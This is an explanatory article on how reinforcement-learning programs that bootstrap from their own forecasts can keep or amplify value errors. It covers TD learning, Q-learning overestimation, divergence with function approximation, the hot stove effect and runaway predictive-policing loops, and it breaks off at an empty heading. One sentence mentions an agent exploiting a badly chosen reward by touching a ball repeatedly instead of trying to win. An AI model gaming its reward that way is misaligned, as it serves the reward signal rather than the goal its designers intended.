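# Detecting self-reinforcing value errors in systems that learn from their own predictions

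## Value estimates, learning from one's own predictions, and what counts as an error

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from the numerical rewards that follow its actions. Many of these programs forecast how much reward lies ahead, and improve each forecast by comparing it with a training target based on their own later forecasts instead of waiting for the final outcome. The program often uses the same forecasts to choose its actions, which affect the outcomes it observes. A mistaken forecast can therefore distort the target used to correct it, and can also keep the program from observing outcomes that would reveal the mistake. A self-reinforcing value error is an error in a reward forecast that persists or grows because of the program's own training targets or its choice of data.

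### States, rewards and values

In the standard setting, a program called the agent makes decisions, and everything it acts on is called the environment. At each step, the environment is in some state $s$. The agent takes an action $a$ and receives a reward $r$ (a single number), and the environment moves to a new state $s'$. The agent chooses actions using a policy $\pi$, which gives each action a probability in each state. The standard assumption is that the state contains everything about the past that affects the future. This is called the Markov property, and a model that has it is a Markov decision process.

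The return is the sum of the rewards from some moment on, with later rewards counting for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less later rewards count. If $\gamma$ is 0, only the next reward counts, and if it is close to 1, distant rewards count almost in full. A value function gives the expected return. $V^\pi(s)$ is the average return of an agent that starts in state $s$ and follows policy $\pi$, and $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the average return if the agent first takes action $a$ and then follows $\pi$. "Value" here means only expected return, not human values.

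Suppose, for example, that a public office runs a system for handling complaints. The system can *close* each new case, which gives a reward of 0.5 and ends the episode (one complete run from start to finish), or *refer* it, which gives no immediate reward and leads to a follow-up state. The follow-up state gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. With a discount factor of 0.9, closing has a value of 0.5, the follow-up state has a value of 1, and referring has a value of $0 + 0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$. These values hold under any policy because the system has no choice to make in the follow-up state. The best policy is therefore to refer every case.

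The sum for referring uses a general fact. The value of an action equals the reward it brings at once plus the discounted value of wherever it leads, on average:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r + \gamma\, Q^\pi(s',a')\,\right]$$

where $a'$ is the action that the policy picks in $s'$. This is the Bellman equation, and it is what allows a program to learn from its own predictions.

### Learning from outcomes and learning from forecasts

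An agent seldom knows the true values and has to estimate them from experience. The direct way is to wait for the end of the episode, add up the rewards and move the estimate some way towards the total:

$$V(s_t) \leftarrow V(s_t) + \alpha\,[\,G_t - V(s_t)\,]$$

The step size $\alpha$ sets how far. This is Monte Carlo estimation, and its target is the return actually observed. Temporal-difference (TD) learning, which Richard Sutton proposed in 1988, replaces the observed return with one observed reward plus the current estimate for the next state. Its simplest version is TD(0):

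$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\,]$$

Updating an estimate towards a target that contains another of the system's own estimates is bootstrapping.

*Temporal-Difference Learning*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook, illustrates both rules with a drive home from work. The rewards are elapsed minutes, without discounting, so the value of a state is the expected time left in the trip. When the driver leaves the highway, they expect 15 more minutes. Ten minutes after the exit, they are stuck behind a slow truck and expect 10 more. The TD target for the highway exit is $10 + 10 = 20$ minutes, five more than the forecast, so a step size of one half moves the estimate from 15 to 17.5. The rest of the trip takes 13 minutes, which makes the observed time from the exit 23 minutes. A Monte Carlo update would move the estimate by half of the eight-minute error, from 15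 to 19, but only after the driver gets home.

If the estimates stay fixed during the trip, the Monte Carlo error equals the sum of the TD errors along the way, each multiplied by the discount for its distance. From the highway exit on, the TD errors are 5, 3 and 0 minutes, which add up to 8. The two methods use these errors to correct different estimates. Under TD(0), the three minutes lost behind the truck correct the estimate for being behind the truck. They affect the estimate for the highway exit only on later trips, when it is updated toward the corrected estimate for being behind the truck.

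A program that must choose actions needs values for actions. Q-learning keeps a table of them and, after each step, makes the update

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,]$$

Because of the maximum, the target uses the table's highest current value for the next state, whichever action the agent actually takes there. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, applies the rule to a corridor of three cells, where the agent moves up or down and earns a reward of 1 only for stepping out at the bottom. The discount is 0.9, the step size is 1 and every entry starts at zero. In the first episode, every target is zero until the agent steps out of the third cell at the bottom, which sets the entry for that move to 1. In the second episode, the agent moves down from the second cell to the third. The reward is 0 and the highest entry in the third cell is 1,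 so the new entry is $0 + 0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$. In the third episode, the entry for moving down from the first cell becomes $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$.

All of these figures are right. But the agent only ever received zero reward in the first two cells, so the 0.9 and the 0.81 each depend entirely on the entry for the next cell. If that entry had been wrong, the value computed from it would have been wrong in proportion.

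Because its update takes a maximum over actions, Q-learning can estimate the best policy's values from data that another policy collected, including old logs. Estimating the return of one particular policy from another's records is a related problem called off-policy evaluation. Murphy notes that Q-learning's estimates converge to the true values if they are stored in a table, the step sizes shrink suitably, and the agent visits every state-action pair infinitely often. Q-learning programs therefore usually take a random action a small fraction of the time.

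### Why anyone bootstraps

Cheikhi and Russo (2023), in *On the Statistical Benefits of Temporal Difference Learning*, name delay and variance as drawbacks of waiting for real outcomes, a habit that may look safer given the risk. The delay arises because a Monte Carlo target needs the whole episode, whereas the TD target is ready at every step, as *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) points out, and some tasks never end. The variance arises because the observed return adds up every random reward until the episode ends, so it is right on average but can be far off in any one case. The TD target contains only one random reward and one random transition.

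Cheikhi and Russo give the example of a shop that tests 100 designs of a web page. Few visitors click through to the checkout, which is the same for all designs, and few of those who click go on to buy. To use invented numbers, suppose each design gets 1,000 visitors, 5% of them click, and 4% of those buy. Each design then averages two sales, so a direct estimate of its sales rate has a typical error of about 70% of that rate. TD learning instead multiplies each design's click rate by a single estimate of how often checkout visitors buy, based on about 5,000 checkout visits across all designs. This reduces the typical error to about 15%.

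TD's advantage over Monte Carlo depends on how much different histories pass through the same later states, and it disappears when they never do. In one of Cheikhi and Russo's simulations, a random process 120 steps long with five states at each step, TD cut the mean squared error of a state's value to about a fifth of the Monte Carlo figure. TD did up to 100 times better at estimating the difference in value between two states, which is what matters when choosing between them.

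Bootstrapping is commonly described as trading variance for bias, because it replaces a noisy observation with a steadier estimate that may be wrong. In *On the Variance of Temporal Difference Learning and its Reduction*, Pan and Schölkopf (2026) find this account incomplete. If a table starts with the true values, TD updates can only add noise, and it is not obvious that the noise stays small. They prove that, for tables updated in synchronized rounds with fresh samples for each state, the long-run variance of TD is never greater than that of Monte Carlo. The two are equal in the worst case, when the estimates being averaged all rise and fall together. TD therefore usually has lower variance, but this is not guaranteed, and the proof does not extend to neural networks.

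Learning from one's own predictions introduces bias. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that the target contains the agent's current estimate of the next state's value instead of the true value, so the bias shrinks only as that estimate improves. If the estimate is off by some amount, the target is off by $\gamma$ times that amount on average, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. An agent can reduce the multiplier from $\gamma$ to $\gamma^k$ by observing $k$ rewards before using an estimate. With a discount factor of 0.9 and ten steps, about 35% of the error remains, but the extra rewards add noise.

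An incomplete description of the state is another source of bias, and better forecasts do not remove it. If some page designs attract visitors who are more likely to buy once they reach the checkout, a single checkout estimate is wrong for every design whose purchase rate at the checkout differs from the average, because the state leaves out information that helps predict whether a visitor will buy.

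### Value error, TD error and Bellman error

The word "error" has at least three meanings in this literature, and it is important to distinguish them. The value error is the estimated value minus the true expected return of the policy $\pi$, $Q(s,a) - Q^\pi(s,a)$. This is the quantity one would like to know, but Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022) point out in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* that it is often impossible to measure, because the true value function cannot be obtained without a full model of the environment.

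The TD error is the gap between a prediction and its bootstrapped target on one observed step:

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

It is the bracket in the TD(0) update, and the bracket in the Q-learning update is its counterpart for actions. Any program that learns in this way computes it constantly, so it costs nothing to record. The Bellman error is the expected value of the TD error for a given state and action, over all the rewards and next states that could follow. (Fujimoto and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, which changes the sign of both and nothing else.)

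If a state gives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability and the episode then ends, its true value is 0.5. An estimate of 0.5 has zero value error and zero Bellman error, but every visit still produces a TD error of plus or minus 0.5. A large TD error may therefore be due entirely to chance. The TD error and the Bellman error coincide only when both the environment and the policy are deterministic.

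If the Bellman error is zero for every state and action, so is the value error. This standard theorem requires the Bellman error to be zero even for state-action pairs that the agent has never tried.

Suppose the complaints system wrongly estimates the value of the follow-up state as 0.4 instead of 1. Bootstrapping from that estimate, it values referring at $0 + 0.9 \times 0.4 = 0.36$. This is less than the 0.5 for closing, so the system closes every case and forgoes $0.9 - 0.5 = 0.4$ of discounted reward each time.

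| | True value | System's estimate | Value error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a case | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| The follow-up state | 1 | 0.4 | −0.6 |
| Referring a case | 0.9 | 0.36 | −0.54 |

The error for referring is 0.9 times the error for the follow-up state because the system carried that error back one step rather than making a new one.

### Two loops

The 0.4 estimate is used in two separate loops. In the target loop, the system uses estimates to train other estimates. Here, the 0.4 enters the target for referring and produces the 0.36. In the data loop, estimates determine which actions the system takes and therefore which data it collects. Because 0.36 is less than 0.5, the system refers nothing, so its records contain no visit to the follow-up state. A program that learns by TD from a fixed archive has only the target loop, while one that picks its own actions but learns from complete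 observed returns has only the data loop.

Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, separated the two experimentally. They trained pairs of agents on Atari video games, using a form of Q-learning with a neural network instead of a table. The active agent played and learned. The passive agent made the same kind of updates on the same data in the same order, but its own actions never entered that data. Across 57 games, the passive agent generally failed to learn adequately from data that was sufficient for the active agent.

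They then trained the passive network on targets from the active one instead of its own. The passive network's inflated values disappeared, but its play hardly improved in all but the easiest of the four games shown. Ostrovski and colleagues conclude that bootstrapping amplifies the failure but does not cause it. They attribute it mainly to data in which some actions are rare, combined with a network that extrapolates badly to those actions. Their ranking of causes may not hold for every system, since they studied networks and a table with three entries does not extrapolate at all. But the experiment does show that correcting the targets can leave a fault in the data uncorrected.

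### A wrong reward is a different fault

All three errors are defined relative to the given reward, so a value function can be perfectly accurate even when the reward is badly chosen. Murphy mentions a football-playing agent that earns extra reward for touching the ball and may learn to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win. Such an agent might still predict its future reward without error.

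The same could happen at the complaints office. Perhaps the reward of 0.5 for closing a case stands for staff time saved, and nobody subtracted anything for people whose problems remain unsolved. The estimate of 0.5 would still have a value error of zero. Comparing forecasts with recorded rewards could not reveal the fault, because the records contain it too, so someone would have to ask the complainants. Better data can correct a value error, but a bad reward has to be replaced. The two faults can even offset each other. If referral helps nobody and its reward of 1 is a mistake, a system that undervalues referral does the right thing by accident, and correcting its value error would make the service worse.

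## How learning from its own estimates keeps an error in place

The complaints system values the follow-up state at 0.4 instead of 1, so it values referring at 0.36, below the 0.5 for closing. If the staff now make it refer some cases, every referral ends with the true reward of 1, which is the evidence the system lacked. How quickly the system corrects the value of referring depends on the target it learns from.

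### Delay

With a step size of 0.1, each update moves the estimate a tenth of the way to its target. If the system learns from observed returns, the target for referring is 0.9 every time. The first referral raises the estimate from 0.36 to $0.36 + 0.1 \times (0.9 - 0.36) = 0.414$, the second raises it to 0.463 and the third to 0.506. Referring now has a higher estimated value than closing, so the system starts to choose it.

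With TD(0), the target is 0.9 times the current estimate for the follow-up state. At the first referral that estimate is still 0.4, so the target is 0.36. The value of referring is already 0.36, so it does not change. The reward arrives one step later and raises the estimate for the follow-up state to 0.46. At the second referral the target is $0.9 \times 0.46 = 0.414$, and the value of referring rises by a tenth of the gap between it and the target, to 0.365. The value of referring passes 0.5 at the tenth referral.

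| Referrals so far | Follow-up state, TD(0) | Referring, TD(0) | Referring, observed returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400 | 0.360 | 0.360 |
| 1 | 0.460 | 0.360 | 0.414 |
| 2 | 0.514 | 0.365 | 0.463 |
| 3 | 0.563 | 0.375 | 0.506 |
| 5 | 0.646 | 0.404 | 0.581 |
| 9 | 0.768 | 0.482 | 0.691 |
| 10 | 0.791 | 0.503 | 0.712 |

After $n$ referrals, the estimated value of referring is too low by $0.54 \times 0.9^n$ if the system learns from observed returns and by $(0.54 + 0.06n) \times 0.9^n$ if it uses TD(0). Both errors shrink to zero, so delay alone does not make an error permanent. But the system acts on the estimate in the meantime. If it refers only one case in 100, at random, the seven extra referrals TD(0) needs take about 700 more cases, nearly all of them wrongly closed.

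The delay grows with the distance to the reward. Suppose every estimate starts at zero and only the last step of an episode gives a reward. Under TD(0), the estimate for the tenth state from the end takes almost 100 episodes to reach half its true value, compared with seven when learning from observed returns with the same step size.

The usual remedy is to observe several rewards before using an estimate, but this adds noise. In the complaints system, observing two rewards instead of one would remove the delay. *Adaptive Temporal-Difference Learning for Policy Evaluation with Per-State Uncertainty Estimates* (Penedones, Riquelme and colleagues, 2019) proposes deciding separately for each state whether to learn from the estimate. The method trains several networks on observed returns and uses the spread of their predictions as a confidence interval. If the TD target falls inside the interval,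 the program uses it, and otherwise it uses the midpoint of the interval. The method needs complete episodes, and if an interval misses the true value, the program has to learn a wrong one.

Penedones and colleagues were concerned with a problem that is harder to fix than delay. So far, each state has had its own entry in a table. Large problems have too many states for that, so programs compute values from a smaller set of adjustable numbers, called weights, which many states share. This is called function approximation, and a neural network is one form of it. Changing the weights to correct one state's value also changes the values of other states.

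In one test, a wall completely separates two rooms, and the true value is zero everywhere in one of them. The network gives similar values to nearby points, so it overestimates a narrow strip along the wall in that room, whether it is trained with Monte Carlo or TD targets. The error stays in that strip with Monte Carlo targets, but it spreads far into the room with TD targets, because the targets along any path towards the wall incorporate the inflated estimates there. More data does not help, since the network cannot represent the sharp change in value at the wall.

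### When visits do not correct the error

When a program that acts on its own estimates overrates an action, it takes that action, receives less reward than it predicted and lowers the estimate. *DisCor* (Kumar, Gupta and Levine, 2020) calls this corrective feedback. It works well when each decision brings its full reward at once. When the target contains another estimate, however, taking the action corrects the error only if that other estimate is right.

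Their example is a tree of seven states: a root, two states below it and four leaves. Two actions lead left or right, and a leaf gives a reward and ends the episode. Every episode passes through the root but only one of the four leaves, so each leaf gets fewer updates than the root, even though the values of all the states above depend on the values at the leaves. The states also fall into two groups. States in the same group share features (the numbers that describe a state to the program), so updating the estimated value of one state changes the estimates for all the others in its group.

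When the program trains on its own episodes, it therefore starts by copying wrong leaf values upwards. Because the values depend on shared features, those updates can then change values that were already correct, and the estimates fail to settle. If the program instead trains on the leaves first and works up towards the root, it reaches the right values in a few rounds.

The complaints system can get stuck in a similar way. Suppose it describes the follow-up state and reopened files identically, so it stores one estimate for both. A reopened file gives a reward of 0.3, and 50 of them arrive for every 100 new complaints, whatever the system does. The system closes new complaints but refers two in every 100 at random. The shared estimate settles at the average reward, $(2 \times 1 + 50 \times 0.3)/52 \approx 0.33$. The estimated value of referring is then about 0.29, so the system keeps closing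 complaints even though the few it refers each earn a reward of 1.

If the system had started by referring 98 of every 100 cases, the shared estimate would have settled at $(98 + 15)/148 \approx 0.76$ and the value of referring at 0.69, so the system would have kept referring. Each policy produces the data that support it. A system that learned from observed returns, with a separate entry for referring, would correct the error, because its target for referring would be 0.9 regardless of how it valued reopened files.

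To track the problem, Kumar and colleagues define value error as

$$\mathcal{E}_k = \mathbb{E}_{d^{\pi_k}}\left[\,|Q_k - Q^*|\,\right]$$

Here $Q_k$ is the estimate after $k$ rounds of training, $Q^*$ gives the values under the best possible policy, and $d^{\pi_k}$ weights each state and action by how often the current policy reaches it. $\mathcal{E}_k$ differs from the value error defined earlier, which has a sign and refers to whichever policy is in question. In the original complaints example, a system that closes every case undervalues referring by 0.54, but the weighting makes $\mathcal{E}_k = 0$ because the system's estimate for closing is exact and it never does anything else.

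Kumar and colleagues measured this quantity in small simulated tasks, mostly 16-by-16 grids, where they could calculate $Q^*$ exactly. They gave the learner every possible transition and varied only the weight each one received in training, so missing data could not explain any failure. The value function was a network with two hidden layers.

Weighting transitions by the latest policy's visits made the value error fall quickly and then level off well above zero, even though the network could represent the right values. Weighting by the visits of all past policies, as a program does when it trains on a replay buffer of its stored experience, led to permanent errors less often. But the value error sometimes jumped, and performance fell with it, even after the policy had become nearly optimal. When rewards were rare, the value error swung up and down and the program learned little. So a lack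 of corrective feedback can make an error persist, or come and go.

They also checked whether errors grew in the states that the policy visited most. With bootstrapped targets, the correlation between visits and growing error was positive for long stretches of training. With the true values as targets, it was negative until learning was nearly complete.

Their theoretical result concerns a larger tree with $H$ levels, in which one action at one leaf gives a reward. They state that Q-learning on the program's own data can need at least on the order of $\gamma^{-H}$ exact updates, which is exponential in the horizon $H$, even when the features can represent the right values almost perfectly. For a discount factor of 0.99, a horizon of 1,000 and at least a 1% chance of taking each action, they give a figure of around a billion updates. Discounting contributes a factor of about 23,000, and the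 1% chance contributes another factor of the same size.

The proof seems to have a gap. One step uses one over the norm of a matrix as an upper bound on the norm of its inverse, but in general this is a lower bound. The step also doesn't exclude an ordinary table, and exact updates on a table would solve this tree in about $H$ rounds. The experiments are better evidence for the mechanism than the exponential rate is.

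The remedy they propose, DisCor, reweights the stored data. A second network estimates how wrong each value is. Its estimate, written $e(s,a)$ here, is the gap between the value and its latest target, plus the discounted estimate for whatever comes next:

$$e(s,a) = |\text{value} - \text{target}| + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[\,e(s',a')\,\right]$$

The second term is the likely error in the target. Each transition gets a weight that shrinks exponentially as this term grows, and a temperature controls how strongly the weights differ. Training therefore concentrates on transitions whose targets are probably accurate, much like starting from the leaves of the tree. This is nearly the opposite of prioritised replay, a common method that trains most on transitions whose value estimates are far from their targets. In the same tests, prioritised replay did poorly when rewards were rare.

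On a benchmark of ten robotic manipulation tasks learned together, DisCor raised the success rate by half over the same algorithm without reweighting. On standard simulated-movement tasks, the two performed about equally well. DisCor can only reweight transitions that the program has already collected. Its error estimate is also bootstrapped, so it can be slow or wrong for the same reasons as the values it is meant to evaluate.

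A later experiment suggests that corrective feedback is weaker with bootstrapping but far from absent. Ostrovski and colleagues trained Atari agents in pairs. The agent that acted on its own estimates usually learned well and the other did not, so acting on the estimates must have supplied some correction.

### Picking the highest estimate

Q-learning has another source of error, which can appear even when the estimates are right on average. Its target uses the highest estimate for the next state, and the highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high. In *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, Thrun and Schwartz (1993) identified this overestimation as a main cause of the failures researchers had seen when combining Q-learning with function approximation.

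Suppose all $m$ actions in a state have the same true value, and each estimate is off by a random amount spread evenly between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$. The highest of $m$ evenly spread random numbers lies, on average, a fraction $m/(m+1)$ of the way up the range. The expected error of the highest estimate is therefore

$$-\epsilon + 2\epsilon\,\frac{m}{m+1} = \epsilon\,\frac{m-1}{m+1}$$

and the target overestimates by $\gamma$ times this amount. With 18 actions, errors of up to 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.9, that is about 0.08 per target. If every state on a long path added the same bias, the total would approach $0.08/(1-0.9)$, or about 0.8, which is eight times the largest original error.

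When values are stored in a table, repeated visits average out the noise, and the overestimation disappears with it under the usual conditions for convergence. Function approximation can leave errors that never average out, and the overestimation then persists. The overestimation does harm when it differs between actions. If it raised every value by the same amount, the program would still choose the same actions.

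Hado van Hasselt proposed Double Q-learning in 2010 as a remedy. The program keeps two value functions, $Q_1$ and $Q_2$, and trains each on different experiences. To update $Q_1$, it lets $Q_1$ choose the best next action but takes that action's value from $Q_2$:

$$r + \gamma\, Q_2\!\left(s', \arg\max_{a'} Q_1(s',a')\right)$$

If $Q_1$ picks an action because it overestimates that action's value, $Q_2$ probably does not share the error. The target can instead be too low on average, because when $Q_1$ picks an inferior action, $Q_2$ returns that action's lower value. A program may take much longer to discover that it has undervalued an action than that it has overvalued one, because it seldom takes actions that look bad.

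Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver ran the main early test for deep learning in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2016). They studied DQN, a program that had learned to play Atari games from the screen image with a neural network. On the games they show, its value estimates were consistently higher than the returns it actually obtained. In two games where the overestimation was extreme, the scores fell as the overestimation began. The paper also proves that errors can cause overestimation even without noise. If a state's $m$ actions are equally good, and the errors in their estimated values sum to zero and have an average square of $C$, the highest estimate is too high by at least $\sqrt{C/(m-1)}$.

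Their remedy, Double DQN, reuses DQN's target network, a periodically updated copy of the value network from which DQN computes its targets. The copy keeps the targets fixed between updates. Double DQN chooses the next action with the current network and estimates that action's value with the copy. This reduced the overestimation and improved scores on several games.

But the copy is only an older version of the same network, so the two share many errors. Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) point out in *Deep Double Q-learning* that Double DQN therefore still overestimates. They trained two value functions that learn from each other's targets, as in the original method, with separate output layers on top of shared ones. Their version did better than Double DQN on 47 of 57 Atari games and overestimated less, though they don't claim that it eliminated overestimation. Even two fully separate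 networks would share errors if they learned from the same incomplete data.

### A reward that raises its own forecast

*Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a "self-reinforcing trap", a loop that does not depend on random noise. A typical network for Atari games turns the screen into features that all actions share, then uses a separate output for each action. Successive screens usually look alike, so an update that raises an action's value on one screen also raises its value on the next.

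Suppose the program moves left, collects a point and arrives at a nearly identical screen. The reward raises the estimated value of moving left on the first screen and, because the screens are similar, on the second as well. If moving left now has the highest estimate on the second screen, the target will include that higher estimate the next time the program trains on this transition, and the estimated value of moving left will rise again.

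If the two values rise together and the program trains on this one transition over and over, each update amounts to

$$Q_{k+1} = r + \gamma Q_k$$

The sequence stops changing when $Q = r + \gamma Q$, which gives $Q = r/(1-\gamma)$. With a reward of 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, an estimate that starts at 1 goes to 1.9, then 2.71, then 3.44, and approaches 10. With a discount factor of 0.99, it would approach 100. These limits are the values of receiving the reward at every step forever. If the reward could be collected only once, the true value is 1.

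The error therefore grows to a limit and stays there. This limit assumes an idealised case, and real training includes other transitions that may lower the estimate. The value $r/(1-\gamma)$ is also sometimes correct, because in some tasks repeating an action keeps producing reward.

Chen and colleagues looked for evidence in the Atari game *Alien*, which has 18 actions. In each training batch of 32 transitions, they counted how often the highest-valued action in the next state matched the action just taken. If the two were unrelated and every action were equally likely, the count would average $32/18$, or about 1.8. They found that the count was consistently higher.

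The many repeats fit their account, but accurate values would also produce them without any trap, since an agent moving along a corridor should usually keep going in the same direction. The count combines transitions that brought a reward with those that did not. Comparing similar transitions of each kind would be a sharper test, because the proposed loop needs a reward to start it. Comparing the estimates with the returns that followed would show whether the repeated actions were overvalued.

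Their remedy is to forbid the repeated action in the target whenever the transition brought a positive reward. They tested this on four games by removing only the rule. The rule clearly helped in *Alien*. In *Amidar*, *BankHeist* and *Breakout* it made less difference, and in some cases the program did slightly better without it. They suggest that frequent rewards make the trap worse in *Alien*, while in games with rarer rewards some amplification strengthens a weak signal. The rule can also create an error, because it makes the target too low when repeating the action is the best choice.

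Chen and colleagues propose a second diagnostic, the spike ratio, which is calculated from the network's weights instead of its forecasts. For each layer, it is the largest absolute weight divided by the 99th percentile of the absolute weights. A layer whose largest absolute weight is 0.5 and whose 99th percentile is 0.05 has a spike ratio of 10. The ratio rose when the program trained more often on each stored transition, especially in the layers after the image-processing part of the network. Chen and colleagues interpret a high ratio as a sign that a few weights dominate and that the network is losing its ability to adapt.

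Their program resets a layer when its ratio crosses a threshold. This too clearly improved results in only one of the same four games, *Alien*, and a reset can erase something useful. The spike ratio is easy to record, but it does not measure value error. For example, multiplying every weight in a layer by ten could change the forecasts enormously without changing the layer's ratio. A high ratio is a reason to look more closely at a network, but the forecasts can be wrong even when the ratio is normal.

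### Errors that grow without limit

The errors described so far shrink, persist, fluctuate or level off, but bootstrapping can also produce errors that grow forever. Boyan and Moore (1994) warned in *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* that replacing a table with function approximation could lead to an entirely wrong policy, even in very benign cases. John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy devised a two-state example small enough to work through by hand.

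The first state leads to the second, and the second leads back to itself. There are no rewards, so both true values are zero. The program has a single weight $w$ and estimates the first state's value as $w$ and the second's as $2w$. Setting $w$ to zero would make both estimates exactly right.

Suppose the program trains only on the move from the first state to the second, with a discount factor of 0.9 and a step size of 0.1. The TD error is $0 + 0.9 \times 2w - w = 0.8w$, so the update is

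$$w \leftarrow w + 0.1 \times 0.8w = 1.08w$$

Every update therefore makes $w$ 8% larger, so $w$ doubles in nine updates and is about 2,200 times its starting value after 100. Each update moves $w$ toward its target of $1.8w$, but raising $w$ by 1 raises the target by 1.8. The TD error grows at the same rate as $w$, so this failure at least shows up in the training records.

The error grows in this example only when three ingredients are present. Without function approximation, the two states would have separate values, and the first value would move to 0.9 times the second and stop there. The error in the second value would remain but not grow. Without bootstrapping, the target would be the observed return of zero, and each update would shrink $w$ to $0.9w$.

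The third ingredient is off-policy data, whose mix of states and actions differs from what the policy being evaluated would produce. An agent following that policy would stay in the second state after its first move. The TD error there is $0.9 \times 2w - 2w = -0.2w$. Changing $w$ changes this state's value by twice as much, so the rule doubles the update, and $w$ becomes $w + 0.1 \times 2 \times (-0.2w) = 0.96w$. Two such updates more than cancel one update from the first state, since $1.08 \times 0.96^2 \approx 0.995$. The policy's own data would supply many of these updates, but an archive might supply none, for instance because the logging policy always took some other action in the second state.

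The error can grow this way even when the program never acts on its estimates. *A Generalized Projected Bellman Error for Off-policy Value Estimation in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, White and White, 2021) discusses a well-known larger example by Leemon Baird in which the policy being evaluated and the policy that collects the data both stay fixed. The paper attributes the divergence to training that weights states by how often the data-collecting policy visits them. On-policy data prevent divergence when the value function is linear (a weighted sum of features), as in the two-state example, but not always when it is a neural network.

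A target network slows the growth but does not stop it. If the program refreshes the target network every ten updates, $w$ grows by a factor of about 1.52 between refreshes, compared with 2.16 over ten ordinary updates. If the program trains long enough to match each fixed target, $w$ grows by a factor of 1.8 at every refresh. Double estimators do not help, because they correct the bias from taking a maximum over actions, and this example has no choice of action.

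Changing the update rule or the weighting of the data can remove the instability. Unlike ordinary TD, gradient-TD methods follow the slope of a well-defined error measure. Emphatic TD gives more weight to states that the policy being evaluated would visit more often. Both are provably stable for linear value functions. Patterson and colleagues report that gradient-TD methods need a second set of learned weights, that corrections for the difference between policies can add a lot of noise, and that practitioners often prefer ordinary TD with heuristics. Their method extends the gradient approach to neural networks, and it was more stable across runs in four small control tasks.

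Reweighting also requires the archive to contain records of the second state leading back to itself. Without them, no choice of weights can supply the updates that would bring $w$ down.

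## How forecasts that guide action shape the data that test them

Without random referrals, the complaints system never tests its low estimate for referring, so the error survives however long the system runs.

By contrast, when a system acts on an overestimate, it collects data that lower the estimate. Suppose the system correctly values referring at 0.9 but values closing at 1, when the true value is 0.5. It closes cases, receives 0.5 each time and, with a step size of 0.1, lowers its estimate to 0.95, then 0.905, then 0.865. After three cases it correctly switches to referring. The estimate for closing stays 0.365 too high because the system no longer closes anything, but the error now does no harm.

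A system that acts on its estimates therefore corrects an overestimate until the error stops affecting its choice, but does not correct an underestimate that keeps it from taking the action. Even correcting overestimates depends on sound targets.

### The hot stove effect

Jerker Denrell and James March named this asymmetry the hot stove effect in *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (2001). The name comes from Mark Twain's remark that a cat who sits on a hot stove lid will never sit on one again, or on a cold one either. Denrell and March argued that learners who repeat whatever has worked become biased against risky and unfamiliar options.

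The bias can appear even if the system starts with no error. Suppose one follow-up in ten fails and returns nothing, so that referring is worth $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$. The system starts with that estimate and learns from observed returns with a step size of one half. A successful referral returns 0.9, so the estimate never rises above 0.9, and a failure cuts it in half, to 0.45 at most. That is less than the 0.5 for closing, so the system never refers again after its first failure. Its estimate then stays too low, even though every return it recorded was accurate, because it collects no more returns from referrals. The chance that it is still referring after ten referrals is about 35%, and after 44 it is about 1%.

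With a step size of 0.1, a failure lowers the estimate by only a tenth of its value, so an estimate of 0.81 would fall below 0.5 only after five failures in a row. Denrell and March likewise found that slower or less precise learning weakens the effect. But a slow learner also stays longer with options that really are bad.

### When searching produces the evidence

In the complaints system, more referrals would bring the estimate closer to the truth. For some other records, more looking moves the estimate further from the truth, because looking adds to the count. Danielle Ensign and colleagues studied such a case in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2018). Police forces use crime forecasts to decide where to patrol, patrols discover incidents, and those incidents go into the next forecast.

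Their model is an urn with balls of two colours, each representing a district. Each day the police draw a ball, patrol the district of that colour and put the ball back. If they discover an incident, they add another ball of the same colour. The share of each colour therefore both records past incidents and sets the chance that the next patrol goes to that colour's district.

Suppose a patrol discovers an incident 60% of the time in district A and 40% of the time in district B, and the urn starts with ten balls of each colour. Allocating patrols in proportion to these rates would send 60% of them to A. But each ball for A leads to new balls faster than a ball for B does, and the extra balls bring extra patrols. Ignoring chance, A's share of the balls reaches 76% after about 735 patrols and 91% after about 19,000, and it approaches 100% in the long run. A smaller difference in rates leads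 to the same result more slowly.

If the two rates are equal, nothing pulls the share towards one half. Starting from one ball of each colour, the share is equally likely to settle at any fraction between 0 and 1, and early luck determines where the police go from then on.

To correct the loop, Ensign and colleagues propose discarding some discoveries. When a patrol finds an incident in A, the police add a ball for A only with a probability equal to B's current share, and vice versa. If A's share is $p$, A now gains balls at a rate of $0.6\,p\,(1-p)$ and B at a rate of $0.4\,(1-p)\,p$. The common factor $p\,(1-p)$ cancels, so A's share settles at 60%. Incidents that residents report also weaken the loop, because they enter the record wherever the patrols are, but Ensign and colleagues found that they do not remove it.

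The urn model shows that accurate records can produce a runaway forecast, but showing that this happened in a particular city takes more evidence. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) cites the crime-prediction program PredPol as software that disproportionately targeted Black and Latino neighbourhoods and reinforced biased policing. A skewed map of forecasts could come from this loop, from records that were already skewed when the program started, or from both. Telling these apart would require knowing how the program's forecasts changed as records from patrols it had directed were added to the data.

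### Forecasts that change the outcome

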